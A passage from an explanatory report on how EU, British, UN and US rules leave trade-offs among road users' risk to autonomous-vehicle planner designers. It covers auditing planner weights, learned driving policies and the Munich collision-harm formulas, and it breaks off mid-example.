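Both clauses also appear under the heading of emergency operation, which the regulation defines by events that need prompt action to limit injury or damage. For ordinary driving, the vehicle must keep "appropriate distances", avoid disrupting traffic and give the highest priority to human life. These rules don't specify how to divide a small risk between two people. There is also no natural point at which ordinary driving becomes an emergency, because the planner works only with probabilities that rise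 and fall. A designer can therefore apply the ban on personal characteristics at all times or only when danger is close. Applying it at all times is easier to defend, because a planner that applied it only near danger could use someone's age to set up a situation and ignore it only once the collision was near.

It is harder to say what counts as a personal characteristic. According to the regulation, the avoidance strategy "should" take account of road users' vulnerability. A cyclist has no steel body around them, but that is a fact about their vehicle, so a planner can presumably allow for it. Frailty, however, is a fact about the person. Suppose a planner estimates the harm from a given impact at 0.8 for a pedestrian of eighty and 0.4 for one of thirty. If it must endanger one of them and a collision is equally likely either way, it will always steer towards the younger one. Its designers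 may have wanted only an accurate injury estimate, but the result is hard to distinguish from weighting by age.

The regulation covers only fully automated vehicles that serve a defined area, run between fixed points or park themselves. Level 3 cars fall under UN Regulation 157 instead, so the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics does not apply to them.

Traffic law settles more about how much room to leave other road users in everyday driving than the ethics clauses do. The EU regulation requires vehicles to obey the traffic rules of the country they drive in. German rules require a motor vehicle to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town and 2 metres elsewhere. Overtaking a cyclist with one metre to spare on a German country road is therefore illegal, however highly the planner scores it. The vehicle can wait, or overtake with at least 2 metres where the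 road and oncoming traffic allow. The designer still decides how much more than 2 metres to leave and how long the passenger should wait to overtake.

The regulation also sets a limit that protects passengers but can endanger people outside the vehicle. Where no specific traffic rules apply, a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers must normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 metres per second squared or less, so that they don't fall. Braking at that rate from 50 km/h takes about 40 metres, whereas hard braking takes about 14. The vehicle may exceed the limit when the risks justify it, as in an emergency. Somebody therefore has to decide how likely a collision with a pedestrian must be before a shuttle brakes hard enough to make its passengers fall.

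### The results Britain proposes to require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and to have "particular regard" to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The draft statement, published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), has ten principles. Most describe good driving, such as obeying the law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, allowing for the weather and behaving predictably. Principle 1 incorporates the Code's advice to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph (48 km/h), and more at higher speeds.

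Only principle 6 covers how risk falls on different people. Under it, vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under principle 7, they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk, and be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

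Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers on the country road create a risk of 1.5 per 100,000 passes for the cyclist, 2.0 for the person in the car and 0.3 for the lorry driver, or 3.8 in total. A fleet that always takes the close line cuts the total to 2.9, nearly a quarter less, but raises the cyclist's risk to 2.0, a third more. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the overall level of risk compared with human driving, so by that definition alone the fleet's risk is not unreasonable. Principle 6 would also require the fleet's maker to explain why cyclists ended up worse off.

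It is less clear whether the maker would fail. "Disproportionate" could mean larger than the increase for other groups, or larger than the benefit to everybody could justify, and the draft does not specify which. The draft also allows unequal improvement. The department cites Waymo's results over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, where its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers and 82% fewer with cyclists, so cyclists gained less than pedestrians but neither group's risk rose.

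Under Principle 7, a British planner should be considerate around older adults and disabled people, while a European one may not weight people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. Principle 7 and the European ban are in some tension, but a designer can satisfy both by making the vehicle slow down early and leave more room near someone who may need it, without assigning that person's life a different value. This works in ordinary driving, where extra care adds a few seconds, but less well if giving an older pedestrian more room reduces someone else's safety margin.

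#### The careful and competent driver

The Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall. Before the Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The department chose the careful and competent driver, which it argues is already a higher standard than the average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

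When the previous government proposed the same "careful and competent" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics think it is too low for a machine that never gets tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that going beyond international rules would delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. The department is right to object to a vague higher standard, but "careful and competent" is vague too, and people at the department's own workshops found it ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the standard more concretely for motorway systems, as a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

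The draft spells out the standard as behaviours that an assessor can test before a vehicle goes on sale. This works well for vehicle control and hazard response but badly for principle 6, because the harm from slightly tight gaps appears only over many journeys. The transport secretary must also report every year on how the whole fleet performs against the principles, and principle 6 is more likely to have an effect through those reports than at authorisation.

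#### Why there is no numerical target

Respondents had suggested targets such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected the idea mainly because the evidence would not be available in time. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and collision figures from vehicles already on the road come too late to help decide whether to authorise them. A fair benchmark is also hard to find because risk varies by road type and some police forces' collision records have been unreliable.

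These are good reasons not to make a collision rate the entry test, but weaker reasons for having no target in the yearly monitoring, when data will accumulate. They also raise a problem for principle 6 that the draft does not address. If there is too little data to show that all collisions have fallen by a given percentage, there is even less for cyclists alone, so an increase in cyclists' risk could go unnoticed for years.

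#### Explainability and the responses so far

The department left out explainability, the ability to give reasons for what a vehicle did, as "best dealt with elsewhere". It said the same of cyber security, but there it named another document that sets out its approach, and for explainability it named none. Respondents had listed transparent, risk-based decisions among the behaviours special to automated vehicles, but none of the principles covers them. A firm could therefore meet all ten principles without being able to explain why its car left 1.5 metres of space for one cyclist and 2 metres for the next.

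The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the industry and the lawyers who answered it want different things. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) reports that the trade body supports the standard and its lack of numerical targets, and wants officials to apply the principles flexibly. Clinch and Chamberlayne's *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* sets out a law firm's view that the wording is too weak. The firm wants vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than "seeking to" do so, and considers "being considerate" a lower standard than careful and competent driving. The change to active steps would matter to designers because a company could meet a duty to seek to minimise risk by showing that it tried, but would have to show what the planner does to meet the stronger duty.

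In October, techUK expected the Department for Transport to analyse the responses next and to consult on the rest of the regulatory framework around the turn of the year. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. Disabled people have particular reason to watch that process, because none of the 80 responses to the department's earlier call for evidence in 2025 came from a disability group. Seven came from developers or manufacturers and eleven from safety and road user groups.

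### Procedures under UN Regulation No. 185

The UN's vehicle standards forum voted for Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave about a month as the expected time until it took effect, but the treaty process takes longer. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries in the underlying 1958 agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they won't apply it from that date.

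The regulation relies on three main procedures. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of audited processes for finding and controlling dangers from design to scrapping. It must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. After launch, it must monitor its vehicles and report how they perform. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on these procedures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

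This approach suits software that meets endless combinations of traffic, since a manufacturer could tune a planner to pass any fixed list of tests. But it lets the manufacturer be the first to define "safe enough". The regulation's general benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they apply that benchmark, and no method would count as better than another. One firm might compare its total crash rate with that of human drivers, and another might test how its cars behave around cyclists. Only the second method would likely show if cyclists bear too much of the risk.

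Neither the session reports nor the summaries of the guidance mention a rule for dividing risk between groups, though a few passages come close. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers test with road users as varied in behaviour and characteristics as those on real streets, and that would count against a firm that tested only with healthy adults. A British proposal on "unreasonable disruption" of traffic clarifies that an automated vehicle may wait at a turn or join a motorway even if others have to slow down for it, but doesn't specify how long they should have to wait. SAE International wanted the frequency and severity of a performance problem to decide whether it creates an unreasonable risk, but frequency and severity can be the same whether the people hurt are mostly drivers or mostly pedestrians.

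Experts have not agreed on whether animals count as road users. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding them to the definition (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The regulation already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question.

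According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has since suggested requirements for what a vehicle should do when it expects remote support and gets none, as happened in San Francisco's power cut. Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to choosing a movement. Such a system may have no separate cost function, so an inspector could not simply read off the weight it gives to a cyclist's safety against a passenger's time.

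The EU regulation's data rules also do not cover how much room a vehicle leaves a cyclist. They require fully automated vehicles to record collisions, emergency manoeuvres and requests to remote staff. The vehicles must record a lane change or a deliberate crossing of a lane line only if it happens within the 30 seconds before certain events, such as a collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre. A firm that wants to know whether its cars habitually crowd cyclists has to collect that data voluntarily.

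### Human oversight and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding them and stopping them. The Act does not apply these duties directly to vehicles covered by EU approval law, including driverless cars. It requires the Commission to take them into account when writing future vehicle rules, including those made under the same parent regulation as Regulation 2022/1426.

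For now, a manufacturer must follow the vehicle rules themselves, which make human oversight optional. A firm may include a "remote intervention operator" in its safety concept. That person can tell the vehicle to stop, or approve a manoeuvre the stationary vehicle proposes, but may not drive it. Tesla's practice of letting staff drive remotely would not fit this role.

If the Commission extends the AI Act's duties to vehicles, applying them to the planner's design would do more good than applying them to individual movements, because a remote operator cannot intervene quickly enough to change those movements.

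### The United States

The United States has no unified federal framework for certifying automated vehicles. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). The states govern how the vehicles operate on public roads.

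The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), took part in the UN negotiations. The United States belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, under which the forum produced a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members are expected to start the process of adopting such a text, but can decide against it if they give their reason in writing. On 31 July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance and opened a year-long comment period. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposed chapters, which include remote assistance, road works, safety cases and encounters with emergency crews. None is about how vehicles distribute risk among road users, and manufacturers would not have to follow the guidance.

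Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reports that operators will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and will face stronger oversight. California's freeway ban also followed incidents that police officers had dealt with in person. State regulators respond to harm that somebody can see and report, which seldom includes vehicles routinely leaving cyclists little room.

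### What a planner designer must still decide

The table lists the main decisions that the law leaves to the designer. A firm that runs one planner in several countries could adopt the strictest rule in each row, but it would still have to make most of the choices in the last column itself.

| Decision | What the rules fix or propose | What the designer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to protect when a collision is unavoidable | Germany and the EU bar weighting by personal characteristics. The EU also bars ranking people outside below passengers. | Whether people outside come first or equal, whether numbers count, and when the ban starts to apply |
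| How to estimate injury | EU rules say the vehicle should allow for vulnerability. | Whether to use age, frailty or a helmet in the estimate |
| How much room to leave a cyclist | Germany requires 1.5 m in town and 2 m elsewhere. Britain's Highway Code advises at least 1.5 m up to 30 mph. | How much more to leave, and when to wait |
| How to share risk in ordinary driving | Britain's draft opposes a disproportionate increase for any group. | Which groups to compare, against what baseline, and how large an increase is too large |
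| How safe is safe enough | The UN and Britain use a careful and competent human driver. | Which drivers and data represent that standard |
| How much delay to accept | EU rules tell vehicles to avoid disrupting traffic. | How many seconds of delay justify a given reduction in risk |
| How hard to brake with standing passengers | The EU limit is normally 2.4 m/s². | How likely a collision must be before the vehicle exceeds it |
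| When to ask for remote help | EU remote operators may advise but not drive. | What triggers a request, and what the vehicle does if nobody answers |
| What to record and explain | EU vehicles must record collisions and emergency manoeuvres. | Whether to log everyday gaps and the reasons for them |

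## Finding the value judgements inside the planner

The law mostly lets the firm decide how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth. An engineer can make this decision without realising it, by raising the weight the planner gives to comfort after passengers complain, or by making the car less ready to brake for what may be a plastic bag. An audit starts from such settings and works back to the value judgements they imply.

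### The audit procedure

The auditor takes one released version of the software and lists every parameter and data choice that changes who bears risk or delay. To find them, the auditor changes each value, reruns the same few hundred recorded scenes and measures whether anyone's clearance, risk or waiting time changes. This is safer than relying on labels, since a setting called "smoothing" may determine how late the car brakes.

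Beside each value, the auditor writes who gains and who loses when it goes up, who set it, when, on what evidence, and who may change it. Sometimes nobody knows who set it. This is worth recording because it means the firm can't trace the resulting risk to a cyclist back to a responsible person. The first lines of a register might look like this, with invented entries in the last column.

| Setting | Who gains when it rises | Who loses when it rises | Who set it, and why |
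|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on progress | Passenger, drivers behind | Cyclists and pedestrians ahead | Product team, after complaints about slow trips |
| Weight on comfort | Passenger | Anyone the car has to brake for | Ride engineer, from test passengers' ratings |
| Minimum gap to a cyclist | Cyclist | Passenger, drivers behind | Legal team, from the national overtaking rule |
| Probability at which a possible pedestrian counts as real | Passenger, drivers behind | Pedestrians whom the sensors detect poorly | Perception engineer, to reduce false braking |
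| Hardest braking expected from the car in front | People in the car in front | Passenger, who arrives later | Unknown |

Even a planner written by hand can contain numbers that nobody chose. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, built sixteen planners from textbook methods and tuned their cost weights and clearance margins by random search, in which a program tries many combinations and keeps the one that scores best. On one benchmark, the score added the collision rate to the average distance between the planner's path and the path a human driver had taken. That sum determines how much departure from the human's path counts as equal to a given rise in the collision rate. Since nobody chose such a margin directly, its register entry should name the benchmark and whoever chose the benchmark.

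### Where to look

**Progress and comfort.** *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes efficiency as completing the task without "unnecessary delay or excessive conservatism", so someone has to decide how much caution is excessive. The comfort terms listed in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) include penalties on braking and on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Either penalty can make a car brake later for a pedestrian who might step out.

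The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses weights of 0.9 for progress, 0.15 for comfort and −1.5 for a collision, but an auditor can't compare these figures without knowing the units of each term. The paper reports that varying the weights had only a minor effect on performance. However, performance was measured by a benchmark score, which could stay the same even if the planner gave cyclists less clearance and passengers more.

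**Minimum gaps.** *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) counts the distance a vehicle keeps from others among the decisions that determine what a fair distribution of risk is. A fixed minimum gap overrides the weights, because the planner rejects any trajectory that breaks the minimum, however much time that trajectory would save. The auditor should check where the software measures the gap from. If it measures from the centre of a bicycle instead of the end of the handlebar, the cyclist gets about 30 centimetres less space.

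**The detection threshold.** Suppose that failing to brake for a real pedestrian is M times as bad as braking for nothing, and that the software gives a probability p that the pedestrian is real. Braking is better when p × M is greater than 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/(M + 1). A threshold of 50% is therefore right only if M is 1, meaning that hitting someone is no worse than braking for nothing. If M is 1,000, the car should brake when p is above about 0.1%. A car that braked hard at every 0.1% probability would hardly move, and real planners can slow the car gently and check again a fraction of a second later. These points justify a higher threshold for hard braking, but not obviously one as high as 50%.

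The same threshold can also affect people differently. The bioethicist Peter Singer says in The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) that some systems detect dark-skinned pedestrians less reliably because of biased training data and camera limitations. If the software is less confident that a dark-skinned pedestrian is there, the car will brake later.

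**Assumptions about other people.** Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving software, derives its following distance from the worst case in which the car in front brakes abruptly, as its technology chief explains in Calcalist's *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution*. For two cars at the same speed v, a simplified version is:

gap = (v × reaction time) + v²/(2 × own braking) − v²/(2 × braking of the car in front)

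At 50 km/h, an automated vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs a gap of 11 metres if its designer assumes the car in front can brake at 8. If the designer assumes the car in front will brake no harder than 6, the gap is 7 metres. The 4-metre difference depends on a guess about another driver, who may be hit if the guess is wrong. Uber's engineers made a similar guess in Tempe when they did not provide for pedestrians outside a crossing.

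**When no option is safe.** Sometimes every candidate trajectory breaks a limit. The software might then choose the least bad one, brake the car in its lane, or follow its last plan while it recalculates. Braking hard protects people in front at some risk to standing passengers and the driver behind. This code rarely runs, so the auditor has to trigger it by blocking every path in simulation, then record whom the car endangers.

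### The price a planner puts on time

If overtaking adds risk r and saves t seconds, a planner whose cost function adds w₁ × risk to w₂ × delay will overtake whenever w₁ × r is less than w₂ × t. This is the same as r/t being less than w₂/w₁, so the ratio of the two weights is the limit on how much extra risk the planner will accept per second saved.

In this example, a harm of 1 means a death, and overtaking a cyclist saves 10 seconds but adds 5 in a billion to the total risk. The added risk is therefore 5 in 10 billion for each second saved. These figures and the two settings below are invented.

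| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk accepted per second saved (w₂/w₁) | 2 in 10 billion | 10 in 10 billion |
| The same limit, as hours saved per death | 1.4 million | 280,000 |
| What the car does behind this cyclist | Waits | Overtakes |
| Expected deaths over 100 million such encounters | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hours saved over 100 million such encounters | 0 | 280,000 |

An engineer who moved from A to B might describe the change as making the car less hesitant. The conversion lets people outside the team debate that change. When the US Department of Transportation appraises road projects, it values preventing a death at roughly $13 million and saving an hour of travel at roughly $20, so preventing one death is worth about 650,000 hours. The overtake saves about 560,000 hours per death, slightly too few to meet that standard, and setting B would accept trades twice as bad.

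The overtake could pass the test and still be unfair. Public appraisal adds up everyone's costs and benefits, but here the passenger saves the time and the cyclist bears much of the risk. The auditor should therefore calculate r/t separately for each person exposed to the risk.

The weights can also mislead. A planner that plans only three seconds ahead does not count a ten-second wait as ten seconds of delay, so the rate at which it actually trades risk against delay may be far from w₂/w₁. The auditor can check this by running the same overtake repeatedly, bringing the lorry a little closer each time, and noting the risk at which the car stops overtaking.

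### When the planner learned from human drivers

To build a planner that learns by imitation, engineers show a neural network recordings of human driving and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its output resembles what the human did next. The resulting planner has no separate weight on delay that someone could look up.

The habits of the recorded drivers therefore become the standard. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and technology chief, point out in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that training a network to predict the most probable human trajectory favours what is "common & incorrect" over what is "rare & correct". Their example is the stop sign, where most drivers slow down without fully stopping. Similarly, if most of the recorded drivers leave cyclists 1.2 metres where the law requires 1.5, the network would learn to leave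 1.2.

In *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, Tesla describes its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla does not say there who decided which driving was of high quality. It also asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit to suit surrounding traffic. In 708 sampled cases where the car exceeded the limit, it drove at or below the median speed of the traffic around it in 98% of the high-speed ones. This comparison uses other drivers as the benchmark. That may be reasonable on a motorway, where a slow car is a hazard, but other drivers' speeding does not make the car's speeding any safer for a pedestrian beside the road.

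### What an auditor can still examine

The obvious place to start is the training data. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026; CARLA is a driving simulator) describes a project that moved from a tiny set of demonstrations to systematically generated routes, because small errors lead an imitating system into situations the demonstrations don't cover. An auditor can ask how many clips include a wobbling cyclist or a wheelchair user in the road, and what the recorded driver did. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) note in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* that even purely learned systems need explicit goals for choosing their training data. The rule for keeping or dropping a clip should be in the register next to the weights. It is harder to undo than a weight because, as Gros and colleagues also warn, removing bad examples can disturb other things the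 network has learned.

Some planners learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, which people can read. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a base penalty of 5 for a collision and a weight of 1.75 for departing from the target speed. According to *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), most earlier research set such weights by expert knowledge, while rewards inferred from human driving are hard to explain. The reward shows what the engineers encouraged, which may differ from what the network learned. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) cites planners with no perception that looked competitive on a common benchmark, so a planner may score well without noticing other people.

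Many firms and researchers also put hand-written filters after the network. UniAD, the learned model that Look tested, has a last step that pushes the planned path away from places where it predicts obstacles. The margins it keeps from them are ordinary parameters that the auditor can read. The auditor can also count how often the filter changes the network's plan.

#### Deleting the pedestrian

Behavioural tests examine a planner's outputs without looking inside it. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased a pedestrian near the car's path from real camera images and compared the plans that six learned planners produced with and without that person. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in only 8.5% of the edited ones, so the erasing mostly worked.

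The researchers ran 246 scenes from Singapore at the recorded speed and at two set speeds. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where that person went. With the pedestrian visible, the planner both changed its path by at least half a metre on average and gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). One planner, SimLingo, moved towards the pedestrian more often than away. Another looked safe because it planned to drive only about half as far as the human driver had.

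Yang and colleagues tested research models, comparing their intended paths on recorded images without letting them drive. SimLingo had been trained only in simulation, and the images showed real streets. The figures don't describe any car on sale, but the method would work on one. Most results became stable within a few dozen images, although testing whether seeing the pedestrian made the plan safer took hundreds. A firm could use the method to test fairness by replacing an adult with a child, or a car with a cyclist, and measuring how far the planned path moves.

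Pass rates are less informative. Tesla reports that its cars passed 99.9% of tests for yielding to cyclists on fixed routes in six European cities. But a car can yield every time and still pass too close, so an auditor would also want to know how much room the car left the cyclist in each run.

### Driving styles as a product decision

Tesla owners make a value judgement when they choose a speed profile. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of Tesla's owner's manual lists five profiles. Sloth stays under the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max does both to a greater degree. The car keeps the owner's last choice for the next trip.

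According to an older Tesla manual, Standard was the default profile and owners could set how far above the detected speed limit the car could drive. The default is now Sloth, as Tesla North reported in January in *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). Many people never change defaults, so this decision probably affected risk more than any engineer's adjustment to a single weight. The Driven reported that owners in Australia got four profiles, which did not include Mad Max.

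In the register, the entry for the Mad Max profile would show that the owner saves time and nearby drivers deal with more lane changes, though only the owner can choose the profile. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, worries that automation takes everyday decisions away from the person in the car, such as when to speed up, let others pass or bend a rule. Profiles return some of those decisions to that person but give cyclists no say.

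The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, contacted Tesla about its Mad Max driving profile in October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. NHTSA told reporters that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). It is fair to hold owners responsible for choosing the profile, but they did not decide how Mad Max weighs a gap in traffic. Tesla's robotaxis may have no driver to hold responsible. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petition rests on three videos, and NHTSA has not decided whether to investigate.

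Tesla's plans would make these choices harder to see. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, called a driver-set maximum speed "an anti pattern" and wrote that the company was working on learning each user's "implied preferences", as quoted in EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*. An auditor can test each of five profiles, but a style that the car infers from each owner's habits has no fixed version to test, so the firm would have to publish the limits within which it can vary.

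Research systems show that the values behind a driving style can stay readable. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a passenger's request selects the reward formula. The comfort formula penalises jerk and gives less weight to speed, but keeps the same reward for obeying traffic rules, so anyone can check which values the passenger may alter.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

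Waymo made a comparable change to its whole fleet, and passengers did not choose it. Its cars were known for extreme politeness until 2025, when people in San Francisco noticed them accelerating and changing lanes more boldly. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. As an example of the more assertive driving, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human would.

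Both reasons are respectable, and one is commercial. Passengers and the drivers behind them save time. The losses are harder to see, but Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told Bindley he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. Nobody was hurt, and a collision database would not include the event.

Waymo argues that its cars can drive more assertively without leaving anyone worse off. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that another of its product directors, David Margines, said that assertive drivers are more predictable and that the company's data showed the new behaviour to be safer. SFist had not seen the data. The argument is plausible for other drivers, who can misread a car that hesitates at a junction, but less convincing for a pedestrian in front of the car. Waymo reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers,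 but that figure covers all its cities and does not compare its cars before and after the change. Running the old and new software on the same recorded crossings, and publishing the gap each version left to each pedestrian, would test the claim more directly.

### Explicit rules or learned behaviour

Gros and colleagues argue that learned systems prevent meaningful human control, because people can't find the values in them or reliably change them. With an explicit goal function, a court can ask why the car left 1.5 metres and an engineer can change the number. Mobileye makes a related argument about safety. Its *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* holds that nobody can guarantee that a fully neural system will avoid lapses of judgement, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, add that such systems often need vastly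 more data for marginal improvements. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative to these systems.

Tesla, which has the opposite interest, makes a good argument in reply. Elluswamy says cars face "mini-trolley problems" all the time, such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane (Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). A rule for puddles would have to allow for depth, visibility, the surface underneath and anyone on the pavement who might get soaked, and other situations would need their own rules. People handle such cases without rules, and Elluswamy argues that a network trained on their driving learns values "aligned with what humans value".

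The reply deals well with variety but poorly with values, because recordings of driving capture what people do, including things they would not defend. The recordings are also made from the driver's seat, so they don't include a cyclist's view of a close pass.

Look's experiment suggests that explicit planners also perform better than their reputation implies. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners outscored UniAD's learned planner when given the same perception software, and the best hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD. But they did no better against cars that steered straight at them, most drove more slowly and got less far, and a newer learned model outscored them all. The simulator added only cars to the scenes, so the results don't show how any of these planners would treat a pedestrian.

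Gros and colleagues favour a hybrid, with learned components under explicit goals. A firm could partly do this by letting a network propose trajectories and rejecting any that break a written limit. The limits would then be in the register, each with an owner and a reason, and the network would still handle puddles. But the network would also choose everything inside the limits. If the written minimum clearance for a cyclist is 1.5 metres, whether the cyclist gets 1.5 or 2.5 still depends on the recorded drivers' habits, and only behavioural tests will show which.

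## Estimating the risk to each road user

A weight on safety multiplies a risk estimate, and a written limit compares that estimate with a threshold, so both depend on how well the planner estimates risk. A planner that treats people individually must estimate the risk that each candidate trajectory poses to each person, several times a second, which leaves no time for a detailed crash simulation. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich published a method designed to be fast enough, along with its code. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) gives the formulas, and *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) explains the choices behind them.

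### From a forecast to a collision probability

The Munich planner generates candidate trajectories by combining several sideways shifts with several target speeds. Each trajectory lasts two seconds, because longer ones took more computing time without significantly improving the driving. A car travelling at 70 km/h covers 39 metres in that time, so the risk estimates leave out any danger further ahead.

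A neural network forecasts the position of every other road user at intervals of a tenth of a second, using a map, up to two seconds of that road user's past positions, and the movements of others nearby. Each forecast is a bell curve of possible positions. The probability of a collision at that moment is roughly the share of the curve that falls inside the space the car would occupy, allowing for the sizes of the car and the road user.

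A planner might model a cyclist's sideways position as a bell curve centred one metre from the side of the passing car, with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. The cyclist would have to be four standard deviations out of place to touch the car, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. If the car moves half a metre further out, the distance becomes six standard deviations and the probability drops to 1 in a billion. In the country road example, the same half metre cut the probability only from 4 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Sudden swerves could explain the difference, since a cyclist who meets a drain cover moves much further than ordinary wobble would suggest. A planner that relies on a bell curve may therefore accept too small a gap.

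The network can also be wrong about the likely position. Tolksdorf and colleagues found in their own simulations that it often gave physically impossible forecasts, with too much confidence about the first moments. They replaced those forecasts with a simple one in which the road user keeps the same speed and rate of turn.

### The harm formulas

For a collision between A and B, the Munich group calculates how much A's speed changes:

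Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the two parties' relative speed. The fraction divides that speed between them according to the other party's mass, so the lighter party's velocity changes more. This is the textbook result for two objects that move off together after an impact.

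A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, then converts the speed change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

H is the estimated probability that the person suffers an injury of at least grade 3, "serious", on the six-grade scale used in crash research. The researchers obtained the c values by fitting the curve to US crash records from NHTSA. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more harm from the same speed change. The value c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

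On this scale, a collision certain to break a thigh bone scores 1, the same as one certain to kill. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against lifelong disability, so a firm couldn't use these figures directly to calculate how many hours of travel its planner saves per death.

### One car and one cyclist

Suppose the automated car on the country road hits the cyclist from behind. The car weighs 1,500 kg and is travelling at 70 km/h, while the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg and are travelling at 20 km/h. Both are moving in the same direction, so α is 0 and the relative speed is 50 km/h. This example uses invented coefficients, with c₁ set to 0.25 per metre per second, c_area to 0, and c₀ to 5 for someone inside a vehicle and 3.25 for someone outside one.

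| | Cyclist | Car passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the relative speed | 1,500/1,600 | 100/1,600 |
| Speed change | 46.9 km/h | 3.1 km/h |
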